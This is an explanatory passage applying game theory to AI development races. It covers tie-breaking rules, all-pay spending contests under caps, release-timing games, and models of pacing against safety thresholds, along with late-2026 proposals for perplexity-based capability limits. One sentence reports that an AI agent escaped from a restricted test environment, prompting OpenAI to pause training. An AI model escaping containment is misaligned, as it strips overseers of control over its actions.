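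A simplified version of an example by Jackson and Swinkels shows how this happens and how reports can help. The private component is worth 0 or 1 to each bidder, and the shared component is worth 0 or 4 to both, with equal probabilities. A bidder usually knows both components, but with probability 2% a bidder is unsure about the shared component and has a private component of 0. The item is worth 2 on average to an unsure bidder.

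Informed bidders bid their values, which are 0, 1, 4 or 5. An unsure bidder should bid below 1, because a bid of 1 or more would sometimes beat an informed rival who bids 1 and knows that the shared component is worthless. If a coin toss breaks ties, those wins cost the unsure bidder at least 0.12 on average, while the extra wins against unsure rivals bring in at most 0.04.

But if both bidders are unsure, each wants to outbid the other at any price below $1, so each wants to make the highest bid below $1, and no such bid exists. If bids have to be in whole cents, unsure bidders can bid $0.99 and informed ones $1. As the steps shrink, both bids approach $1, but the informed bidder still wins whenever they face an unsure one. Breaking a tie at $1 with a coin toss would change that result, and no tie-breaking rule based only on the bids can reproduce it.

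The remedy is to ask tied bidders whether they are informed. If only one claims to be, that bidder wins. Otherwise, a coin toss decides. Unsure bidders can then bid exactly 1. They have reason to answer truthfully, because falsely claiming to be informed would gain them about 0.01 against unsure rivals but lose them about 0.12 against informed ones. An informed bidder with a value of 1 makes no profit at a price of 1, so it has no reason to lie.

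Jackson, Simon and colleagues prove that this method works for a general class of games with private information. Each player chooses an action and reports what they know, and the reports affect the outcome only where the actions leave it open. For a suitable rule, an equilibrium exists in which everyone reports truthfully. A false report cannot help, because it leads to a result the player could nearly have obtained by choosing a different action in a game with very small steps. The players in those games were in equilibrium, so switching actions would have brought no gain.

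The rule in Simon and Zame's 1990 theorem depends only on the players' actions, so the theorem does not give this result. When players of different types choose the same action in the limit, the correct division may depend on their types. Jackson and Swinkels state that a three-bidder version of their example has no equilibrium under any rule that ignores private information.

The new rule can be very complicated, and whoever designs it may need to know a great deal about the players' values and beliefs. Jackson adds that if an equilibrium exists only under a particular tie-breaking rule, a small change in the rule can destroy it. He leaves open whether continuous private information would restore equilibrium under ordinary rules in auctions of his kind.

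### Developers with private evidence of danger

If two AI developers use similar training methods, a test result suggesting that one's system is dangerous is also evidence about the other's. The value of winning to each developer then depends on what its rival knows, so Jackson and Swinkels' private-value theorem does not apply.

Suppose the probability that a shared method causes a disaster is the average of two companies' private test readings, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A company with a reading of 0.2 expects its rival's to be 0.5, so it estimates the risk at 35%. If the company with the lower reading is bolder and therefore wins, a company that wins with 0.2 must have a rival whose reading is above 0.2. That reading is 0.6 on average, which raises the expected risk to 40%. A company that ignores this will take too few precautions.

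This dependence need not prevent an equilibrium. If test results are the only reason for boldness, a rival's boldness is always favorable evidence about the method, and existence proofs for auctions often rely on this kind of ordering. But a company may also rush because its investors are impatient or because it values winning highly. Its boldness is then ambiguous, just as a bid is ambiguous when it reflects both private and shared components of value. In such a race, continuous private information does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists or that ties are rare.

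A regulator or buyer could ask tied companies for their test results, but only a carefully designed rule would give the companies a reason to answer honestly. In an open race, there may be nobody who can ask. Randomness in who wins solves the problem more dependably than private information does, because noise like that in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model removes the jump in payoffs at a tie whatever each company knows.

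## What happens when a limit makes ties common?

Luck and private information make exact ties unlikely because they spread out competitors' scores. A limit on scores makes ties more likely because every developer that reaches it gets the same score. If the top mark on a safety test is 100, two models that both score 100 tie, no matter how much more one developer spent on safety. Developers would also tie if they agreed not to build models above a certain capability and all built up to that limit.

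The effect on competition is easiest to calculate in an all-pay contest, like the earlier one for a $100 million contract, where the loser doesn't get its money back. The prize is now worth 1 to each developer, so spending 0.4 means spending 40% of the prize's value. The higher spender wins, and a coin toss breaks ties. The figures for this contest follow directly from these assumptions.

### Spending without a limit

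No developer would spend more than 1, so we need only consider spending between 0 and 1. The contest then passes Monteiro and Page's test. Whoever wins, the two payoffs add up to 1 minus total spending, so their sum never jumps. A developer can spend slightly more to protect its payoff against small changes in its rival's spending. A developer that already spends 1 can't spend more, but it can't make a profit either, so it would do at least as well by spending nothing. A mixed equilibrium therefore exists.

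The $100 million contest approached this equilibrium as the steps between spending levels shrank. Each developer draws its spending uniformly between 0 and 1, so a developer that spends x wins with probability x and breaks even on average. Each spends 0.5 on average, so their combined spending averages the full value of the prize.

### A limit that both developers can reach

Suppose that spending above some limit K doesn't count. A developer at K can no longer spend more to guard against small changes by its rival, but it doesn't need to. If the rival is also at K, it can only move down, which turns the tie into a win for the developer. The contest still passes the test, unlike the safety race with a legal minimum.

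With K = 0.75, each developer spends 0.75 with probability 0.5 and otherwise spends an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.5. Spending x in the lower range wins with probability x, so it breaks even on average. Spending 0.75 always beats a rival in the lower range and wins half the ties at the limit, so it wins with probability 0.75 and also breaks even. Spending an amount between 0.5 and 0.75 wins only half the time and loses money on average, so neither developer can gain by changing its strategy.

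The developers tie at the limit a quarter of the time, yet each still spends 0.5 on average, as they would for any K between 0.5 and 1. The limit prevents the highest spending but makes moderately high spending more common.

With K = 0.4, both developers always spend 0.4. Each wins half the time and expects a profit of 0.1. A developer that spent less would always lose. Total spending is 0.8.

This is the only equilibrium. A developer can get at least 0.1 by spending 0.4, so in equilibrium it must sometimes win even when it spends the lowest amount it ever uses. This can hold for both developers only if their lowest amounts are the same and they sometimes tie there. If that amount were below 0.4, either developer could gain by spending slightly more to break the tie.

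The result holds only if developers may spend exactly the limit of 0.4. If they had to spend strictly less, a developer could make itself almost certain to win by spending close enough to 0.4. Each would therefore need an expected payoff of at least 0.6 in equilibrium. A prize of 1 can't provide that much to both, so no equilibrium would exist, even in mixed strategies.

### When one developer wins ties

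Suppose that K is still 0.4 but developer 1 wins every tie, perhaps because the buyer prefers its existing supplier. Developer 2 can no longer match a rival at the limit. In equilibrium:

- Developer 1 spends 0.4 with probability 0.6 and otherwise spends a random amount, spread uniformly from 0 to 0.4.
- Developer 2 spends nothing with probability 0.6 and otherwise spends a random amount, spread uniformly from 0 to 0.4.

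If developer 1 spends x, it wins with probability 0.6 + x, so it gets 0.6 on average after costs, whatever x is. If developer 2 spends x, it wins with probability x and breaks even on average. This is still true at 0.4, where developer 2 wins with probability 0.4 because it loses whenever developer 1 also spends 0.4. Neither developer can do better by changing what it spends, since its average payoff would stay the same.

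Developer 1 spends 0.32 on average and developer 2 spends 0.08, so the total is 0.4, half of what it was under the coin toss. Every equilibrium under this rule has the same total. Developer 1 can guarantee itself a profit of 0.6 by spending 0.4, so even the lowest amount it spends must sometimes win. If developer 2 also expected a profit, the two would have to tie at a shared lowest amount, where developer 2 always loses. Developer 2 therefore expects no profit. Developer 1 must then spend the limit at least 60% of the time, or developer 2 could profit by spending just under 0.4. So developer 1 expects a profit of exactly 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 of the prize equals the two developers' average total spending.

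| Limit | Total spending with a coin toss | Total spending if developer 1 wins ties | Ties at the limit with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | None |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100% |

When developer 1 wins ties, developer 2 reaches the limit with probability zero, so the two never tie there. The rule still halves spending, because developer 2 gains nothing by matching developer 1 at the limit. An equilibrium exists under both rules, so an existence theorem alone would not reveal the difference in spending.

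### Spending on safety and spending on capability

If the money buys safety, the safety of the less careful developer matters because both may release their models. When the limit is 0.4 and a coin toss breaks ties, both spend 0.4. If developer 1 wins ties instead, the lower of the two amounts averages only 0.07. A regulator that rewards the safer developer should therefore avoid favouring one company when both reach the top of the scale. It could also use a test with a higher top mark, although in this model raising the mark beyond 0.5 does not increase total spending when a coin toss breaks ties.

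The regulator may want less spending if the money buys capability. But favouring developer 1 affects the most capable model much less than it affects total spending, because the higher of the two amounts falls only from 0.4 to an average of 0.33. Developer 1 also wins 92% of the time, so the rule concentrates the market. The wider gap between the developers could make the leader more careful, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' race, but this contest doesn't include safety choices.

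*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) models safety regulation as an auction and derives the Nash equilibria. The auction is meant to give developers a reason to exceed the required level of compliance, which an ordinary minimum standard does not give them.

The contest above shows how a limited test could affect spending under such a scheme. Suppose that meeting the minimum standard costs 0.3, that every developer finds this worthwhile, and that the safer of two developers gets a reward of 1. Only spending above 0.3 then affects who gets the reward. If the test detects any amount of extra safety, each developer spends 0.8 on average. If it can't detect the extra safety from spending more than 0.7, both developers spend 0.7 when a coin toss breaks ties. If developer 1 wins ties instead, it spends 0.62 on average, while developer 2 spends an average of 0.38, not far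 above the minimum.

### When the developers are unequal

A limit can even increase total spending. Suppose the prize is worth 1 to developer 1 but only 0.5 to developer 2. Without a limit, developer 1 spends a uniformly random amount between 0 and 0.5. Developer 2 spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks an amount at random from the same range. Total spending averages 0.375.

If the limit is 0.24 and a coin toss decides ties, both developers spend 0.24. A 50% chance of winning the prize is worth 0.25 to developer 2, so it makes a small profit on average. Total spending rises to 0.48 because the limit stops developer 1 from outspending its weaker rival, which encourages that rival to compete. The economists Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale described this effect in a 1998 study of caps on political lobbying. The effect depends on the rule for ties, and if developer 1 wins them, the same limit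 reduces total spending to about 0.21.

The outcome also depends on whether the limit applies to what developers spend or to what they achieve. Suppose the prize is again worth 1 to both, but developer 1 has a head start worth 0.1. If the limit is a capability of 0.4, developer 1 reaches it by spending 0.3 and developer 2 by spending 0.4. If a coin toss decides the tie, they expect profits of 0.2 and 0.1, and neither gains by spending less.

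If the limit is instead on spending, as with a cap on training compute, each may spend up to 0.4 and developer 1 can reach a capability of 0.5. Under the coin toss, this contest has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies:

1. Developer 1 is certain to win if it spends anything above 0.3. It never does so in equilibrium, because it could always spend a little less and still be certain to win.
2. Developer 2 can therefore at least tie by spending 0.4, so it expects at least 0.1. Developer 1 expects at least 0.7, since it can win for certain by spending barely more than 0.3.
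3. Both make a profit, so even the lowest capability each one uses must sometimes win. As before, they must therefore tie with positive probability at a shared lowest capability.
4. Developer 1 can always break that tie by spending slightly more, even when developer 2 is at its limit. This contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

Letting developer 1 win ties restores an equilibrium, because developer 1 can then win for certain by spending exactly 0.3. If both developers face the same capability limit, this example has an equilibrium without that rule, because neither can go past the point where they tie.

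### The limits that developers proposed in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026) objects, in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, that limits that can keep moving are not really limits.

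Altman and Brockman argue that developers need shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They say that OpenAI put itself at a competitive disadvantage in September by pausing training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. But as Constantin points out, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

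They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum permitted perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this in November. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal at length. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to commit to "not crossing" common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until methods for understanding and monitoring AI reach a concrete milestone. "Not crossing" allows a developer to be exactly at the limit, and the all-pay contest has an equilibrium only if this is allowed.

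Deciding which developers are tied is harder. Models process text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss, or prediction error, of 910. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,400, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.65. Under a limit of 0.68, the first model could still improve, while the second would already be in breach.

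Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

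Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. It doesn't measure what the model gains in the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which it learns to solve problems and write code by practising and receiving rewards. Two models can therefore tie on loss and differ greatly in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

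In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that developers could game the metric. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They think a perplexity limit would do some good, particularly alongside other measures, but they prefer other ways to slow development.

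### What breaks a tie at the limit

When several developers reach the same limit, the limit doesn't determine which of them gets the customers. If customers choose the model with more reinforcement learning, developers will keep competing on that. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's argument, a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to use the delay to find better training methods.

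The all-pay contest illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose pretraining spending is limited to 0.4, and if both developers reach the limit, they compete again by spending on reinforcement learning, with no limit. As in the original contest, they then spend 1 between them on average and expect no profit, so a tie at the limit is worth nothing to either. The total payoff drops at the tie, so the contest fails Monteiro and Page's test, but it still has an equilibrium. Each developer spends 0.4 on pretraining with probability 0.6 and otherwise spends an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.4. A developer that spends 0.4 wins without a second contest 40% of the time, so its expected winnings exactly cover its pretraining costs.

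The developers tie 36% of the time. On average they spend 0.64 on pretraining and 0.36 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1, the same as without a limit. A stricter limit of 0.2 would move 64% of the spending to reinforcement learning and still leave the total at 1.

Evidence from open-weight models suggests that such a shift could preserve much of the pace of progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that the capability scores of reasoning models with a given perplexity rise 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading closed models, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a limit meant that developers could improve their models only in other ways.

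Developers could also break the tie with safeguards, depending on whether each lab or the whole field has to reach the milestone for passing the limit. Pachocki wrote of "our ability" to understand and monitor AI, which suggests a milestone for the whole field. In Kaplan's summary, the labs wait until "their ability" has reached the milestone, which could mean that each lab has to reach it separately. In that case, the first developer with adequate safeguards could pass the limit alone, and the 36% of spending in the example would go to safeguards instead of reinforcement learning. With a milestone for the whole field, every developer at the limit could pass it at the same time. A developer that paid for the necessary research would then help its rivals as much as itself, so it would have less reason to pay for it.

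## What happens when the choice is a release date or a development speed?

Developers also choose when to release a system and how fast to build the next one, and they can watch their rivals in the meantime. A tie here can be two releases at the same moment.

### A race to release first

In a timing game, each player chooses when to act, if at all, and the game ends as soon as anyone acts. The payoffs depend on who acted and when.

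Suppose two developers each have a system almost ready. If one releases alone, it gains 1 and the other gets 0. If both release at the same moment, each loses 1, because the two hurried systems interact in untested ways and cause an accident that harms both companies. If neither ever releases, both get 0. Economists call this the grab-the-dollar game. It is a preemption game, in which each player prefers to act before the others.

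In one equilibrium, one developer releases at time 0 and the other never does. The second would lose 1 by also releasing at time 0 and would gain nothing by releasing later. But no equilibrium has both developers using the same strategy. If each releases at time 0 with probability p, releasing at time 0 brings 1 − 2p on average, while releasing a moment later brings almost 1 − p, so each would do better to wait whenever p is positive. If p is zero, each developer is first at most half the time, but either could be almost certain of being first by releasing at the very start.

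Simon and Zame's approach would provide a symmetric equilibrium by replacing the joint loss with a coin toss, as it did with the collision on the one-lane bridge. A modeller cannot make that replacement here, because the loss comes from an accident. It could be reasonable if a joint release only left customers to choose between two safe systems.

### Many rounds in one instant

A symmetric equilibrium does exist if the developers can release only on fixed dates, such as once a day. As Laraki, Solan and Vieille explain in *Continuous-time Games of Timing* (2003), each developer then releases with probability ½ on every date until the game ends. Releasing brings 1 or −1 with equal probability, which averages 0, and waiting also averages 0, so neither developer can do better by changing strategy. On any date, both release with probability ¼ and exactly one does with probability ½, so the race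 ends in a joint release one time in three.

As the dates move closer together, the odds stay the same but the race ends sooner. In the limit, each developer is certain to release at time 0. Taken literally, this means they release together and each lose 1, although they get 0 on average for any spacing of the dates. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) describes the symmetric equilibrium as natural in discrete time but hard to justify in continuous time, where a complicated pattern of action and reaction becomes certain action at one moment.

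In 1985 Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole dealt with this by adding an intensity to each player's usual strategy, which gives the probability of having acted by each time. The intensity is the probability of acting in each of an unlimited number of rounds within a single instant. If the players' intensities are a and b, the rounds end in joint action with probability ab/(a + b − ab). When both are ½, this is one third, the same as with separate dates. The payoff from a joint release is still −1, so a tie has the same physical consequences as before.

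The same idea works for other payoffs. Let L be the payoff from acting alone, F the payoff from being second and M the payoff from acting together, where L > F > M. A player is indifferent between acting and waiting when the other player's intensity is (L − F)/(L − M). As the advantage of being first, L − F, shrinks to zero, so does the intensity, and joint releases become rare.

Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, show that some standard equilibria in research on investment timing lacked a sound foundation. They provide one for games in which payoffs change at random, and prove that preemption games have equilibria that remain valid from every later point.

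### Two developers and three

Laraki and colleagues keep the ordinary definition of continuous time, without intensities, and prove that every two-player timing game has an approximate equilibrium if payoffs are bounded and change continuously over time. The equilibrium strategies remain nearly optimal when the players can act only on fixed dates that are close enough together.

An exact equilibrium may not exist. Suppose player 1 gets 1 if exactly one player acts and 0 if both act together, player 2 gets the negative of this, and later payoffs count for less. Player 1 can get as close to 1 as it likes by acting at a random moment soon enough after the start, so an equilibrium would have to give it exactly 1. That would require one player to act at time 0 for certain while the other waited, but player 2 could then do better by making the opposite choice at time 0.

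With three players, even an approximate equilibrium can fail to exist. In an example by Laraki and colleagues, payoffs run in a circle. Here the players are companies A, B and C:

| Who releases first | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B alone | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C alone | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| A and B together | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B and C together | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C and A together | −1 | 1 | 0 |
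| All three together, or nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an equilibrium exists, possibly in mixed strategies. If the race is certain to end at time 0, at least one company, say A, must be certain to release then. B does better by holding back, whatever C does. C then releases too, because releasing gives it 0 and holding back gives it −1. But with C certain to release, A does better by holding back, just as B did. So there must be some chance that nobody releases at time 0. If nobody does, each company can get almost 1 by releasing immediately afterwards, before the others. In equilibrium, all three must therefore expect nearly 1 from that point on, which is impossible because their payoffs always add up to zero.

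The example needs this circular pattern, which nothing in AI competition obviously produces. Laraki and colleagues also prove that when all players are in the same position and discount the future, an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies exists for any number of players, although the players may have to act at different times. Three developers in the same position who discount the future would therefore have such an equilibrium.

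Private information is a more realistic reason why an equilibrium may not exist, even with two players. In a zero-sum example by Bich and Laraki, player 1 gets 1 by stopping first and −1 by stopping second. A tie gives player 1 either 3 or −2, with equal probability, and only player 2 knows which. Player 1 cannot guarantee an average above −½, and player 2 cannot hold player 1's average below −¼, so no approximate equilibrium exists. Developers would be in a related position if only one of them knew how badly their systems would interact.

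Reny's test can also fail in a timing game that has an equilibrium. In another example by Laraki and colleagues, the payoffs are (3, 1) if company 1 releases alone, (0, 0) if company 2 releases alone and (2, 1.5) if they release together. Both releasing at time 0 is an equilibrium. The test fails where company 1 releases at time 0 and company 2 waits. Company 2 would gain by also releasing at time 0, but if company 1 were even slightly late, company 2 would release alone and get nothing. Company 2 therefore cannot secure more than the 1 it already gets, and company 1 already gets its highest possible payoff.

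### When both sides share the catastrophe

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, applies preemption to the deployment of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all human cognitive work. Two rivals each decide when to deploy. Deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. A safe system is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. An unsafe one costs each rival D. The payoffs are

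leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is therefore better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the leader expects a profit only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region" because rivals deploy there even though they expect a loss.

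Suppose I = 10, π = ½, D = 100 and the winner takes everything. Leading is better than following once V exceeds 20, but deployment is profitable only if V exceeds 120. At V = 60, the leader's expected payoff is −30 and the follower's is −50. If D doubles, the first threshold stays at 20 and the second rises to 220.

This comparison leaves out a third case, in which nobody deploys. If V stays at 60 and neither rival ever deploys, both get 0. Deploying would bring −30, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Tan excludes this case by taking the rival's acceleration as given. That assumption is easier to defend if both rivals expect V to keep rising. Suppose both plan to deploy when V reaches 120, and each has an even chance of being first. Each then expects −25, the average of 0 and −50. Deploying at 110 instead would bring −5, so each prefers to deploy earlier. The same reasoning applies at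 110 and at each lower value, down to 20, where leading and following are equally bad.

Tan's two remedies make leading less attractive compared with following. A penalty of 200 that only the deployer of an unsafe system pays would raise the first threshold from 20 to 220, the value at which deployment benefits the two rivals jointly. Giving the follower about 45% of the prize would have the same effect. But different beliefs about safety can make matters worse by lowering the threshold. A developer that thinks its own system is 60% likely to be safe and its rival's only 50% prefers leading to following at any V above zero, instead of only above 20.

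Tan gives no payoff for simultaneous deployment. This omission matters little if the race ends at the first threshold, where L equals F, because the intensity in Fudenberg and Tirole's solution is zero there and joint deployment has probability zero. But Tan places the current race inside the suicide region, where the intensity is positive, so joint deployment can happen and its payoff matters.

Suppose that at V = 60 two systems deployed together are each safe with probability ½, independently, and that the rivals split the value if both are safe. Each then expects ¼ × 30 − ¾ × 100 − 10 = −77.5. By the formula above, the intensity is 20/47.5, or 42%, and the rivals deploy together 27% of the time. This raises the probability of catastrophe from 50% to 57%. The size of D now matters too. If D were 1,000, the rivals would deploy together only 4% of the time, because each would be more afraid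 of a joint deployment, but at least one of them would still deploy immediately.

### Firms that choose their speed

A release is a single, irreversible act, but developers can also speed up or slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. They wrote the paper in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace.

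Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. Firm i's capability, A_i, grows at the speed it chooses. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. When the leading firm is a distance D above it, disaster arrives at the rate λ_0 + φ(D), where φ starts at zero and never falls as D grows. If λ_0 is positive, the risk jumps when the leading firm passes the threshold. Firm i earns profit at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where A_j is its rival's capability, until a disaster ends all profits. A firm therefore gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, and its own progress has the larger effect because α is greater than β.

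Profits jump when the leading firm passes the safety threshold, not when one firm draws level with the other. A firm exactly at the threshold runs no risk, so the payoff is of the "more than K" kind.

### Plans that do not determine what happens

Continuous time creates a further problem, which Fudenberg and Koh illustrate with a plan. Each firm races unless its capability exactly equals the safety threshold, and then it moves at speed g. Suppose g is ½, both firms start at 0 and the threshold starts at 1. After 2 units of time, both firms and the threshold are at 2.

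Two paths are then consistent with the plan. The firms could stay on the threshold at speed ½, which is completely safe, or they could keep racing, which is dangerous from then on. Racing is consistent with the plan because the firms would be on the threshold only for an instant, and their speed at a single instant has no effect on capability. At every other moment they would be off the threshold, where the plan is to race.

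Fudenberg and Koh respond with a rule for which paths are admissible. At each point, the firms may move at the speeds their plans prescribe there, at the speeds prescribed at points arbitrarily close to it, or at any average of these. In the example, each firm on the threshold may therefore move at any speed from ½ to 1, so both paths are admissible, as is a path on which the firms follow the threshold for a while and then race.

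Allowing averages ensures that some path always exists. Suppose a firm pauses whenever it is above the threshold and races otherwise. Once it reaches the threshold, racing would take it above, where it should pause, and pausing would let it fall below, where it should race. Averaging lets it stay on the threshold by moving at speed g, which is an average of 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing).

When several paths are admissible, each firm values the plans by the path that is best for it. Fudenberg and Koh value deviations the same way, so in equilibrium no firm can gain by deviating, even if the deviation leads to the admissible path that is best for that firm. They also require a single path to give both firms their assigned payoffs, so the firms cannot count on different futures.

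Like Simon and Zame's method, this one starts with the values near a jump, adds all their averages and selects from the resulting convex set. But Simon and Zame select payoffs so that an equilibrium exists, while Fudenberg and Koh select paths by a criterion fixed in advance and calculate the risk from the leading firm's actual position. If they averaged risks instead, a firm exactly on the threshold could face any hazard from 0 to λ_0, which would change a physical fact of the model.

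Choosing the best path is optimistic, since two firms following the plan in the example might race past the threshold. The equilibrium in which firms keep pace with safety depends less on this optimism because, under its plans, tied firms pause if they are slightly above the threshold, which corrects a small overshoot.

Fudenberg and Koh construct the strategies and check directly that one admissible path gives both firms the stated payoffs and that no path open to a deviating firm gives that firm a higher payoff. They rely on neither Simon and Zame's theorem nor Reny's.

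### When firms race and when they keep pace

They focus on equilibria that hold from every starting point and in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and threshold. They compare two plans. Under the racing plan, both firms always move at full speed. Under the pacing plan, firms that are tied on the threshold move along it together, and a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader decides whether and when to wait.

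The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant disaster rate that would make racing from the threshold exactly as profitable as it is under the actual risk. If φ is always zero, it equals λ_0. There are three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium do firms that are tied on the threshold pace forever.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
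- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ and a discount rate of 3 in one illustration. With these values and a constant hazard λ above the threshold, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Each firm's payoff, divided by its initial rate of profit, is 0.4 from pacing forever and 1/(2 + λ) from joint racing. If λ is 0.4, joint racing yields 0.417. A firm can guarantee at least this much by racing, whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to accept the 0.4 from pacing.

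If the effective hazard λ is 0.9, racing is worth only 0.345, so both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples with this hazard, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets 0.345 if it races too, and 0.340 if it slows down until the rival catches up and then races. By slowing down, it gains a short period of safety but loses the lead. Once λ exceeds 1, the safe period is worth more than the lost lead, so a leader on the threshold would slow down for a while even against a rival that never does.

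Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favor pacing. Even when pacing is an equilibrium, not every starting point is safe. If the leading firm is already far above the threshold, it would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that it keeps racing.

A greater danger thus discourages racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the firms avoid disaster if both slow down, and each can respond if the other speeds up again. It does not affect the deployment threshold in Tan's model, because rivals there choose between leading and following, and the catastrophe is equally likely either way.

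### Progress that rivals cannot see

A firm can respond only to what it sees, and AI companies often have internal models that are more capable than their public ones. Fudenberg and Koh therefore consider a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals learn of the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when its profits and risks begin. During the lag, a firm can secretly race while its rival keeps pace with safety. By the time the rival finds out, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps if both race afterward.

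In the lower region, pacing is impossible at any lag, and in the upper region it is possible at every lag. In between, if the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium only up to some maximum lag. Solving their condition with the numbers above gives:

| Hazard λ | Value of joint racing (pacing = 0.4) | Equilibria without a lag | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.417 | Racing | Pacing impossible |
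| 0.6 | 0.385 | Racing and pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | Pacing | No limit |

One unit of lag is the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. For the cases with a lag, Fudenberg and Koh use ordinary Nash equilibrium, which need not hold from every starting point. By that weaker standard, it is always an equilibrium for both firms to race from a tie, even at a hazard of 1.2, because a firm that slows down alone loses profit without reducing the risk its rival creates.

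Firms can therefore gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, inside the company. In the example with a hazard of 0.6, cutting the lag from 0.2 to 0.05 would make pacing possible, but racing would remain an equilibrium, so the firms might still race.
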